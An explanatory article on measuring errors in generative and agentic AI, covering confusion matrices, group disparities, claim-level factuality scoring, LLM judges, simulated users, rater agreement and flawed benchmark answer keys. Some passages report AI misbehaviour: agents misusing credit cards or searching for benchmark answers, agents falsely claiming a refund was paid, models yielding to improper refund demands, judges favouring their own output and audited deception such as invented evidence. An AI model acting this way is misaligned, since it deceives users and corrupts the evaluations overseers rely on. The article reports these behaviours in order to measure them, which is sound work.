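# Error and outcome-distribution metrics for generative and agentic AI systems

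## What is measured, and why open-ended and multi-step systems are harder to score

Error metrics for artificial intelligence (AI) are numbers that summarise how often a system goes wrong, in which direction, how badly and for whom. Developers use them to choose between versions of a system, and companies cite them when they decide to release a product or tell a regulator that it complies. Most familiar metrics come from classification, where a system sorts each case into one of a few categories, such as spam or not spam.

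Those metrics work poorly for two newer kinds of system. A generative system produces open-ended content such as free text, code or images. An agent carries out a task over several steps, usually by calling tools, such as a customer database or a payment service, and reacting to what they return. The two kinds overlap because most current agents are built around a language model. A run is one attempt at a task, and the same agent can do different things on different runs. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's actions and the resulting observations.

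### The classifier case

Suppose a shop uses a classifier to decide refund claims. The classifier gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and the shop pays if the score is at least 0.5. Later, an employee checks 200 past claims against the refund policy, 100 from customers in group A and 100 from group B. The results form a confusion matrix, a table that counts claims by the classifier's decision and the correct decision.

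| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claim, paid (true positive) | 54 | 38 |
| Valid claim, refused (false negative) | 6 | 12 |
| Invalid claim, paid (false positive) | 8 | 2 |
| Invalid claim, refused (true negative) | 32 | 48 |
| **Accuracy** (correct decisions / all claims) | 86% | 86% |
| **False positive rate** (invalid claims paid / all invalid claims) | 20% | 4% |
| **False negative rate** (valid claims refused / all valid claims) | 10% | 24% |
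| **Selection rate** (claims paid / all claims) | 62% | 40% |

Accuracy is the same for both groups, so it doesn't show that the classifier makes different kinds of mistakes in each. In group A it mostly errs by paying claims it should refuse, and in group B by refusing claims it should pay. A group B customer with a valid claim is more than twice as likely to be refused as a group A customer with a valid claim.

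The selection rates differ by 22 percentage points. A perfect classifier would still have left a gap of 10 points, because 60 of the group A claims were valid and only 50 of the group B claims were. The classifier's errors account for the other 12 points.

Which error rate matters most depends on whom the mistake harms. Hiring is an example in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates will want high recall, the share of good candidates that the system picks (one minus the false negative rate). An employer with many weak applications will care more about precision, the share of those picked who are good. In the refund example, precision is 87% for group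 A and 95% for group B, so by that measure the classifier looks better for group B, even though it refuses that group's valid claims more often. A well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, centred on a similar table, and *Predicting Crime* goes through the published error rates for Black and White defendants.

### What the arithmetic took for granted

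All of these calculations depend on conditions that are so common in classification that people rarely state them. Each claim had one right label, which staff could work out from the policy. The classifier gave one output per claim and would give the same output if run again on the same claim. It based each decision on a numerical score, so the shop could move the threshold to trade false negatives for false positives, or check whether claims scored 0.9 were valid more often than claims scored 0.6. The claims came from a fixed population that did not react to the classifier. The shop also knew which group each customer belonged to.

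Scoring becomes harder if the shop replaces the classifier with a chatbot, because a reply has no single right label. Suppose a customer writes that a pair of headphones died after five weeks and asks for a refund. The policy allows returns for any reason within 30 days, and a repair, replacement or refund for faulty goods within a year. A good answer might say yes and ask for the receipt, or set out the three remedies and ask which one the customer prefers. A third answer might explain that the 30-day window has closed but leave out the rule on faulty goods. Every sentence in it is true, yet the customer gives up on a refund that the shop owes. It isn't obvious whether to count this answer as one error, half an error or none. The International Network's guidance describes open-ended evaluations as having many possible correct responses, which graders often need a rubric, a written list of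 criteria, to judge.

Language models also fail the condition of one output per input, because they usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero does not remove the variation, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, because the variation has other sources, such as the way a provider batches requests on its servers. If the chatbot mentions the rule on faulty goods in seven answers out of ten, it is not obvious which cell of the confusion matrix the question about headphones belongs in.

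A language model's probabilities describe wording and don't directly measure whether an answer is correct. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If "Yes" and "Certainly" are equally likely openings to the same correct answer, each gets only part of the probability, and neither figure is the chance that the answer is right. The difficulty is smaller for multiple-choice questions, where an evaluator can compare the probabilities of a few fixed options. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate mode of scoring from judging generated text, and warns that the same model can score differently under the two. Some companies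 that serve models over the internet return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position, so an outside evaluator may not see the full set.

The assumption of a fixed population was already weak for classifiers, because customers and their habits change. It is weaker for chatbots, because the customer's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, so two versions of a chatbot soon receive different questions. A chat window also has no field for group membership, and the text may or may not contain hints such as a name or a dialect. Even when the group is known, the chatbot has not selected or rejected anyone, so there is no selection rate to compare. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which deals with how language models treat different users, describes unequal treatment as differences of degree in quality, tone and content.

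### The same refund, handled by an agent

Agent tasks bring back some of the lost structure because a run can end in a definite outcome, such as a refund that has or hasn't been paid. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund, with several graders scoring each run. One checks the final state of the shop's systems to see whether the ticket is resolved and the refund has gone through. Another checks the tool calls to see whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, and sent a confirmation. A language model with a rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and relied on the policy it had looked up. The run is also limited to ten turns.

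Each run now gets four verdicts instead of being compared with one right label, and the verdicts can disagree. Suppose the agent pays the right amount and is polite throughout, but never checks who the customer is. The outcome is correct, but the same agent will also pay impostors. This run fails if it must satisfy every grader, but passes with 75% if the shop weights the four graders equally and sets the pass mark at 70%. Both schemes are in use, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows which one was used. Checking the final state of the database shows whether the payment exists. Reading the conversation can't establish this, because an agent may tell the customer that the refund is on its way when no payment has been made.

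Benchmarks, the public sets of test tasks that developers use to compare systems, have counted good runs as errors and inaction as success, and the headline score would not reveal either problem. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

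Scoring only the final state misses some misconduct. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) used a language model to help inspect the logs of 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. The inspection found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks and searching the web for the benchmark instead of solving the problem. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026), a paper on agents for the mining industry, raises a similar concern and argues that accuracy, precision and recall are poorly suited to agents. Two agents with the same completion rate can differ in how safely they work and how much they spend.

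The error rate also depends on whether one counts steps or runs. Suppose the refund agent makes 100 runs of eight steps each, and a reviewer finds ten wrong steps, all in six of the runs. The error rate is 1.25% per step or 6% per run. Raza and colleagues score text systems by the output and agents by the whole trajectory. Scoring the whole trajectory seems the better default when people care about whether the task went right. The steps are also not independent. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in a trajectory can cascade into actions with serious effects. For example, an agent that opens the wrong customer's account at step two may carry out every later step correctly and still refund the wrong person.

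The population is also less fixed than it was for the classifier. Testing an agent on thousands of real customers is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a second language model play the customer. Caban describes a study that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. A success rate from simulated customers is therefore an estimate for a population that differs from real customers. Of the classifier's conditions, a known group for each customer is probably the most likely to still hold, since a shop's account records may contain an age or an address. Unlike the classifier, the agent gives a numerical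 score only if someone asks for one.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Many people would call the refund classifier biased because it erred in one direction for group A and in the other for group B, but a statistician might use the word for something else. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026), written for lawyers and judges who encounter this ambiguity, separates statistical bias, meaning inaccuracy in a model or its data, from discriminatory bias, meaning harmful or unfair treatment of a protected group. Narrower versions of both ideas are helpful for measurement. Systematic error is error that recurs in the same direction over repeated runs, and group disparity is a difference in outcomes or error rates between groups of people.

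Systematic error and disparity between groups can each occur without the other. If an agent should refund $40 to each customer but always leaves out the $5 delivery charge, everyone gets $35. The error is consistent, and there is no disparity between groups. Another agent might pay every customer in group A exactly $40, but pay customers in group B $30 half the time and $50 the other half. The average error is zero in both groups, so there is no systematic error. This agent would pass a check on average payments even though nobody in group B ever receives the right amount.

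Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. That is true on their wide definition of statistical bias, which covers almost any mismatch between a model and the world, but the erratic agent is a counterexample on the narrow definition. Disparity can also occur without error, since the perfect refund classifier would still have paid 60% of claims in one group and 50% in the other.

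A metric cannot establish on its own whether a disparity is unfair. Emory and Grossman illustrate this with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who uses it in secret cheats the other players, but a school class cheats nobody by building the same die for a challenge where the teacher rewards sixes and allows any method. Rolling the die a thousand times would reveal the weighting but would not distinguish the two cases.

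### Candidate measures, and no settled standard

No standards body has settled which measures developers should report for systems like these. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closest, but its documents are still drafts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, covers agents but gives organisations a method for designing their own assessments rather than a fixed list of measures. The International Network's guidance excludes both agents and the interpretation of results. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the network's members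 were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents when they met in Seoul in July 2026.

Open-ended and multi-step systems are harder to score partly because they arrived while measurement of older predictive systems was still unsettled. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, told GovCIO Media for *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" measuring those older systems. Raza and colleagues are among the researchers who have proposed measurement schemes. Theirs has eight dimensions, from capability to efficiency, but they say it still needs testing in real deployments.

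For now, three families of candidate metrics look most useful. Measures of systematic error test whether mistakes are consistent over many runs, such as whether a refund agent tends to pay too little. They require a right answer to compare with, or at least an agreed sense of what "too little" means, which is easy to establish for a payment and hard for the tone of a letter.

Calibration measures show whether people can trust a system's stated confidence. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration has to be checked separately for each group, because if 90% of those answers are correct for group A and 70% for an equally large group B, the system will look calibrated overall. This check requires a stated confidence and a known group, neither of which the chatbot supplied.

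In the remaining family, trusted reviewers check a sample of outputs, and the evaluator uses their verdicts to estimate the error rate for all outputs. Evaluators often combine these with cheaper verdicts from an automated judge, a language model that scores another system's output. This approach requires the least of the system under test, because it works on free text and trajectories and needs no stated confidence, but it requires more of the reviewers. In its guide, Anthropic advises that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a task, but evaluators often don't report whether their graders would. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no statistic for how far their raters agreed beyond chance.

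## Defining an error when many answers are acceptable

Counting errors in open-ended output requires choosing a concept, a unit, a population and an estimand. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) take these four choices from an earlier framework for measuring generative AI and build them into an auditing tool at Microsoft. The concept is the behaviour that counts as an error. The unit is the item being judged, such as a claim, an answer, a step or a whole trajectory. The population is the set of cases that the error rate should describe. The estimand is the exact quantity to estimate over that population, such as the expected share of conversations without a violation. Two evaluators who choose differently can publish different error rates for the same system without either making a mistake.

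### Choosing the concept

In the headphones example, the worst of the three replies told the customer that the 30-day window had closed and left out the rule on faulty goods. That reply contains no false statement, so the reply as a whole counts as an error only under a wider definition, which includes anything that leaves customers with a false belief about what the shop owes them. The wider definition seems closer to what the shop should care about, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to judge what the customer would have believed.

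Fogliato and colleagues faced the same choice when they audited chatbots for deception, which can mean stating a falsehood, creating a misleading impression or exaggerating what the system can do. Their definition compares what the chatbot conveys with a reference basis, meaning the documents, tool outputs and scenario facts that the audit treats as true. A chatbot fails if it contradicts this material or claims more certainty than the material supports, provided that a correction could plausibly change what the user understands or decides. In one of their examples, a chatbot calls a plan approved when approval still depends on a safety review. The headphones reply fails for the same reason. They decided against counting only intentional falsehoods because a transcript doesn't reveal intent, and against counting only plainly false statements because that would have missed omissions and invented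 sources.

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that regulators have relied too much on factual accuracy. They also count oversimplifying, flattering the user and implying a consensus that doesn't exist as hallucinations, a term that usually means false or unfounded output from a language model. A factual check would miss all of these. But their list also includes a "subservient tone", and two raters could easily disagree about whether an answer is subservient or just polite.

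A definition of error also has to cover systems that decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. One model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no specific answer to the other 52%. The other, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. One minus accuracy equals the error rate only if the system always answers or the evaluator counts every abstention as an error.

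Code raises a similar problem, even though a computer can test it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The study found that project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automated tests. The error rate therefore differs greatly depending on whether a solution must pass the tests or be good enough to use.

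### Scoring by claim or by answer

If the chatbot writes a reply with 20 factual claims and one is false, the error rate is 5% by claim and 100% by answer. If it writes 100 replies with 20 claims each, and 40 claims in total are false, the rate by claim is 2%, but the rate by answer depends on how the false claims are distributed. It is 40% if each false claim is in a different reply, and 4% if four replies contain ten each.

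The choice between the two scoring methods can change which system looks better. In 2025, OpenAI used both to score the same answers from four of its models and showed the results in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
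| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o by claim and slightly worse by answer. Its answers contain more claims, so each one has more chances to go wrong. Both gaps are small enough that they could be noise. The two columns also measure different things, because only the second leaves out minor mistakes. In gpt-5-thinking's case, an answer held about 7.5 claims on average. If 4.5% of those were wrong and the mistakes fell at random, roughly 29% of answers would contain at least one. The chart's much lower 4.8% could mean that most mistakes were minor, that they clustered in a few bad answers, or both.

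Claim-by-claim scoring became popular with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *Embedding Trust* (2025) describes it, a language model splits a text into atomic facts, each holding a single piece of information, and checks them against a reference document. The score is the share of facts that the reference supports. Under the FActScore-style instructions in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), the grader must reject any claim the reference doesn't mention, so a true claim can count as an error if the reference leaves it out.

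According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's way of extracting facts only suited biographies. SAFE, a 2024 successor, works in other domains by searching the web for evidence on each claim. It also discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, and critics found that this removes many claims an evaluator could have checked. VeriScore, another successor, extracts only verifiable claims and penalizes answers with too few supported claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure and gives the formula. If an answer makes A verifiable claims and the evidence supports S of them, precision is S/A. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of correct claims a good answer in that domain should contain. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10,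 in a domain where K is 16, has precision of 0.8, recall of 0.5 and a score of about 0.62.

VeriScore would still pass the headphones reply. If K is three and the reply makes three true claims, it gets full marks, because recall counts the true claims in a reply whether or not the customer needed them. VeriFact, a 2025 method, compares an answer with a list of facts it should contain, according to *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026). It would catch the omission if someone had put the rule on faulty goods on the list. FaStFact, another newer method, mainly makes the process more efficient. *ElementCheck* (2026) reports that it skips searches for claims the model can settle with confidence and gathers longer passages of evidence for the rest.

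All of these methods depend on how the software splits the text into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that FActScore-style splitting often cuts claims too finely and weakens information about who said something and how certain they were. "The minister said the bridge might close" could become "the bridge will close", which is a different claim with a different verdict. Splitting can also hide mistakes. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a splitter that changes a person's date of birth while extracting it, so the altered claim passes the check and the original is never checked. Evaluators who report an error rate per claim should therefore name the splitter they used and preferably check a sample of its claims against the original text.

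For agents, the choice is usually between labelling each step and labelling the whole run. Outcome scores can miss policy violations, and agents with similar scores can differ greatly in how often they commit them. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents as airline customer service staff and looked at tasks where the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. *Errors and confidence across many steps* covers the difficulties of labelling every step.

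### Which cases, and which quantity

The same system can have a low error rate on ordinary requests and a high one on difficult requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety scores on conversations built around cases that the company's existing models were handling badly, and notes that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A difficult set is useful for comparing two versions of a model, particularly once both score near 100% on easier cases, but its error rate is not an estimate of how often users will get a bad answer in ordinary use.

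In an audit like ASSERT's, the population is whatever conversations the test design produces. Fogliato and colleagues point out that sampling more of these conversations reduces uncertainty about that artificial population but does not make it more like real use. To claim anything about real users, an evaluator needs a separate argument connecting the test conversations to real use. When Fogliato and colleagues audited how a system responds to people in crisis, compliance in the worst-case conversations differed from compliance in a naturalistic mixture by more than 30 percentage points.

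The estimand has to specify how verdicts on individual criteria combine into a verdict on the whole conversation. Under ASSERT's rule, a conversation fails if it violates any applicable criterion. Suppose a judge wrongly flags each criterion independently with probability α. The judge will then fail a conversation that violates none of its k applicable criteria with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k, or about kα when kα is small. If α is 2%, the false failure rate is 2% with one criterion and about 18% with ten. An evaluator can therefore make a system look worse just by writing a more detailed rubric. A judge's mistakes probably aren't independent in practice, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

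A rule that fails a conversation only when it violates most of the applicable criteria would reduce this problem, but it would also pass conversations with one serious violation. Another option is to weight errors by severity, which *The spread and severity of outcomes over repeated runs* covers.

### How far the measurement choices moved one result

Fogliato and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by auditing GPT-5.5 for deception. They combined six kinds of deceptive behaviour, such as inventing evidence and agreeing with an unsupported claim, with four kinds of conversation, in which the user either relies on the answer for a decision, starts from a false premise, challenges an inconsistency or asks for an official account. Five scenarios for each combination gave 120 test cases. Another model, Grok-4.3, played the user for up to six turns. GPT-5.5 then judged its own transcripts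 using a rubric of ten criteria. Six described the deceptive behaviours, and four described things a good answer should do when the occasion arises, such as admitting uncertainty.

The judge found 82% of the conversations compliant. Rescoring the same transcripts five more times gave between 81% and 83%. Generating new conversations from the same scenarios three times gave between 82% and 87%. Fogliato and colleagues treat that range as the noise floor, so a movement of a few points after a model update would not be evidence of a change.

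Several reasonable changes moved the compliance rate further. Compliance rose above 90% when GPT-5.5 played the user instead of Grok-4.3. On the original transcripts, it was 80% with Opus-4.7 as the judge and 95% with Grok-4.3. It was about 80% when the GPT-5.5 judge could flag a violation on any plausible evidence, and above 90% when the evidence had to be unambiguous. Compliance also varied by kind of conversation, with 77% for false premises and 87% for requests for an official account.

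They then ran the same scenarios on two more systems and had all three judges score every transcript. The table gives the percentage of each system's 120 conversations that were compliant.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 under audit | Opus-4.7 under audit | Grok-4.3 under audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus-4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok-4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first under its own judging, second under Opus-4.7 and last under Grok-4.3. Opus-4.7 scores 64% when GPT-5.5 is the judge and 97% when it judges the same conversations itself. GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 each rank themselves first, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output, but Grok-4.3 does not rank itself first. Grok-4.3 flagged only 11 of the 360 transcripts, so its ranking depends on very few verdicts. Probably the only safe conclusion from the table is that Grok-4.3 did worst under both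 of the stricter judges.

Judges still disagreed when the rubric was simpler. When they gave one overall verdict on each of GPT-5.5's transcripts instead of scoring ten criteria, GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 both found 84% compliant but disagreed about 20 of the 120 conversations. The results for individual criteria also depended on the judge. Every system's weakest point was making false statements when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and giving way to pressure over several turns when Grok-4.3 was. If a developer used these scores to decide what to fix, the decision would depend as much on the judge as on the system.

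Deception may be unusually hard to define. In a similar test of whether a system guesses sensitive facts about people, the overall rate moved by no more than about six points under any of the changes. Fogliato and colleagues suggest treating a gap between systems as decisive only if it is larger than the shifts that reasonable changes in measurement produce.

### Simulated users

The rise to above 90% with a different simulated user is hard to interpret, because GPT-5.5 might have behaved better in those conversations or the new user might have given it fewer opportunities to fail. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examined how realistic simulated users are by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers by following a written policy and using a database. The simulated customers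 were more cooperative, giving more information at the start and pushing back less often when the conversation went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more generously.

Simulated customers may also break the rules of the task by leaking information, inventing facts about the situation or ending the conversation early (*UserProxyBench*, 2026). If a simulated customer volunteers an order number that the agent should have had to ask for, the agent's task becomes easier, and readers can't tell this from its score.

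These faults don't affect all groups equally. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the four-country comparison mentioned earlier, found that simulated users were the poorest stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Its measure of the error between simulated and real outcomes, which Caban quotes, was 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for AAVE speakers. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent serves groups equally well therefore needs real users from those groups, because a simulation could hide a disparity or create one.

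### What disagreement between raters means

Two judges can report almost the same error rate while flagging different cases. When GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 judged GPT-5.5's conversations in the deception audit, the overall error rates they reported differed by only two points. But of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only ten. GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual slips, while Opus-4.7 more often flagged mild concessions under pressure.

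The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7, gave the same verdict on 94 of the 120 conversations, or 78.3%. Both passed most conversations, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. GPT-5.5 flagged 22 conversations and Opus-4.7 flagged 24. Judges who flagged that many at random would agree 69% of the time, so kappa is (0.783 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.30.

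Cohen's kappa suits only two fixed raters who sort every case into categories. Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters if each case gets the same number of ratings. For scales such as one to five, or when ratings are missing, Caban recommends Krippendorff's alpha, which can treat a one-point difference as less serious than a four-point one. An intraclass correlation suits two fixed raters who give continuous scores.

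Low agreement often means that the definition leaves too much open, though it can also mean that the raters were careless. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated language models' responses on mental health and reached an alpha of −0.203, which is worse than chance. It seems unlikely that all three were incompetent. Caban's own survey of 55 papers gives a cleaner test. The same four raters, one human and three language models, answered several questions about each paper, so differences in agreement between questions must come from the questions themselves. Alpha was 0.834 on which agreement statistic the paper reported, which a reader can look up, but only 0.536 on whether that statistic suited the study's design.

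Repeating the ratings helps to separate the two explanations, because a careless rater will contradict their own earlier verdicts, while a careful rater with a different standard will repeat them. The GPT-5.5 judge's overall rate barely moved over five repetitions, which suggests a different standard, although individual verdicts could have changed and cancelled out. A more detailed rubric would probably increase agreement between the judges, but as Fogliato and colleagues note, that agreement would reflect the choices built into the rubric. Agreement that a reply breaks a rule doesn't show that the rule defines deception well.

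Agreement also depends on how finely raters have to distinguish cases. For *CUADebug* (2026), two annotators examined 204 failed runs by agents that operate a computer. Before discussing the cases, they agreed on the broad type of error in 94.6% of runs, but in only 85.8% on the detailed subtype and the step that caused the failure. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, and a correction would matter most for the broad types because there are fewer of them to choose from.

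Even good agreement can conceal a consistent bias. In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) asked a financial expert to check 50 of an automated judge's verdicts on whether a test scenario would expose a particular fault in an agent. The two agreed on 43, for a kappa of 0.72. In all seven disagreements, the judge had given the scenario credit and the expert had not. Kappa does not show the direction of disagreements, which here makes the judge's count of successful tests too high. *Estimating accuracy from an audited sample* explains how to correct a rate for such errors.

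A fixed grading rule has no second rater, so agreement between raters cannot be used to check it. Caban imagines a question asking for the capital of France and a grader that marks any answer containing "Paris" as correct. The grader would always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." In one study that Caban cites, a grader that searched for matching text agreed with human annotators hardly more than would be expected by chance (a kappa of 0.049), although the annotators agreed well with each other (0.835).

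### Whether unreliability compounds

An agent's score may depend on flawed tasks, an unrealistic simulated user and an unreliable judge all at once. Caban argues that the effects of these problems multiply, so the validity of the final score is at most V1 × V2 × V3. V1 is how well the tasks represent the ability of interest, V2 is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V3 is how well the judge agrees with an independent standard. Each is at most 1. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the validity of the score is at most 0.42.

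Caban rightly calls this a heuristic and not a theorem. The three numbers measure different things on different scales, so their product has no obvious meaning. The model also assumes that faults at each stage are independent, which may not be true, especially if models from one company write the tasks, play the user and judge the result. The final rate might also be close to the truth by accident, because a simulated customer who is too easy to please raises an agent's score and an overly strict judge lowers it. The basic warning still seems right, since a good judge can't make up for a conversation that no real customer would have had.

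The thresholds that go with the model are also proposals. Caban suggests an intraclass correlation of at least 0.70 between results with simulated and real users. For agreement between raters, Caban suggests an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or fairness, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released or complies with regulations. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for reliable ones. Caban adds the 0.70 level and matches each level to a use. Caban also proposes requiring independent validation before anyone bases an important deployment decision on a score whose overall limit is 0.50 or lower.

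A safety test that just meets both of its minimums has a limit of 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49, which is below the overall threshold even if its tasks are perfect. Caban could not calculate the overall limit for any of the five benchmark configurations examined. All but one score agents with a fixed rule, which leaves V3 undefined, and nobody had published the necessary comparison with human graders for the other. For now, reporting the three figures separately seems more useful than multiplying them.

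### When the answer key is wrong

Tasks with a definite outcome avoid many of these disagreements, but only if the answer key is right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used the airline tasks from tau-bench after an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50. Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks separately and found problems in 25. Nine had an expected solution that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had faults in the database or the grading.

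When Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, the average chance that an agent would succeed on a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. Part of that rise may be a selection effect. They developed their criteria by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not the answer key is wrong. However, they checked each flagged task by hand, and the overlap with the earlier audit makes it unlikely that selection explains most of the rise.

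When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 clean tasks, accuracy was uniformly higher on the clean tasks, and the most noticeable improvement in reliability was in calibration. If an agent is 90% confident on every task and solves 90% of them, but all 24 flawed keys reject its correct solutions, its measured success rate is about 47%, and it looks wildly overconfident solely because of the keys. Consistency between runs didn't reliably improve, perhaps because a wrong key can reject the same correct solution every time.

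Wrong answer keys can also change which method scores highest. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy in a Complex Dynamic Environment?* (2025) compared several ways of building an agent on the airline tasks. With all tasks included, an agent that reviewed its own work succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a standard tool-calling agent. Without the tasks that had wrong answer keys, the tool-calling agent led 55.3% to 51.7%.

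SWE-bench Verified shows that careful review doesn't guarantee a sound answer key. Its 500 problems were chosen from 1,699, each of which three software engineers had reviewed independently. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written.

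In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so many valid solutions failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems already make up about 16% of all 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are flawed.

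Such tests reward models that have already seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled this parameter from the software's release notes. The same flawed tests can therefore make one model look worse than it is and another look better. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

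Tests can also be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) produced 133 altered versions of the reference solutions to 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use the command line. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133. An audit that looks only at failures, as OpenAI's did, would miss this kind of fault.

Legal rules are a difficult source of answer keys because they change and differ between countries. Luong and Sanyal wrote 125 requirements for testing agents in finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, each with a citation. One requires a firm to report cash transactions above $10,000. When they audited the list, they found that 24 requirements misstated the rule in force and another 46 had outdated or incorrect citations. A further 31 relied only on sources that were non-binding or that they couldn't identify or verify. The remaining 24 passed, but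 only AI agents had checked them. Seven of the 25 faults they planted also misstated the rule the agent was supposed to break.

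## Separating systematic error from random error

An error rate doesn't show whether the same cases go wrong every time. Suppose refund agent A has a 70% chance of handling each claim correctly, while agent B always succeeds on 70% of claims and always fails on the other 30%. If a shop runs each agent once on every claim, both have an error rate of about 30%. The shop could tell them apart by running them again, because agent A would fail on a different set of claims and agent B would fail on the same ones.

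### The decomposition

Statisticians separate the two kinds of error by splitting the mean squared error into squared bias and variance. Take one task and run a fixed agent on it many times. Let Y be the outcome of a run, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p be the average outcome, which is the agent's chance of success on that task. The target is 1, so a run misses it by 1 − Y. This equals (1 − p) + (p − Y). The part in the first brackets is the same on every run, and the part in the second changes from run to run. Squaring the sum and averaging over runs gives:

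average of (1 − Y)² = (1 − p)² + average of (Y − p)²

error = bias squared + variance

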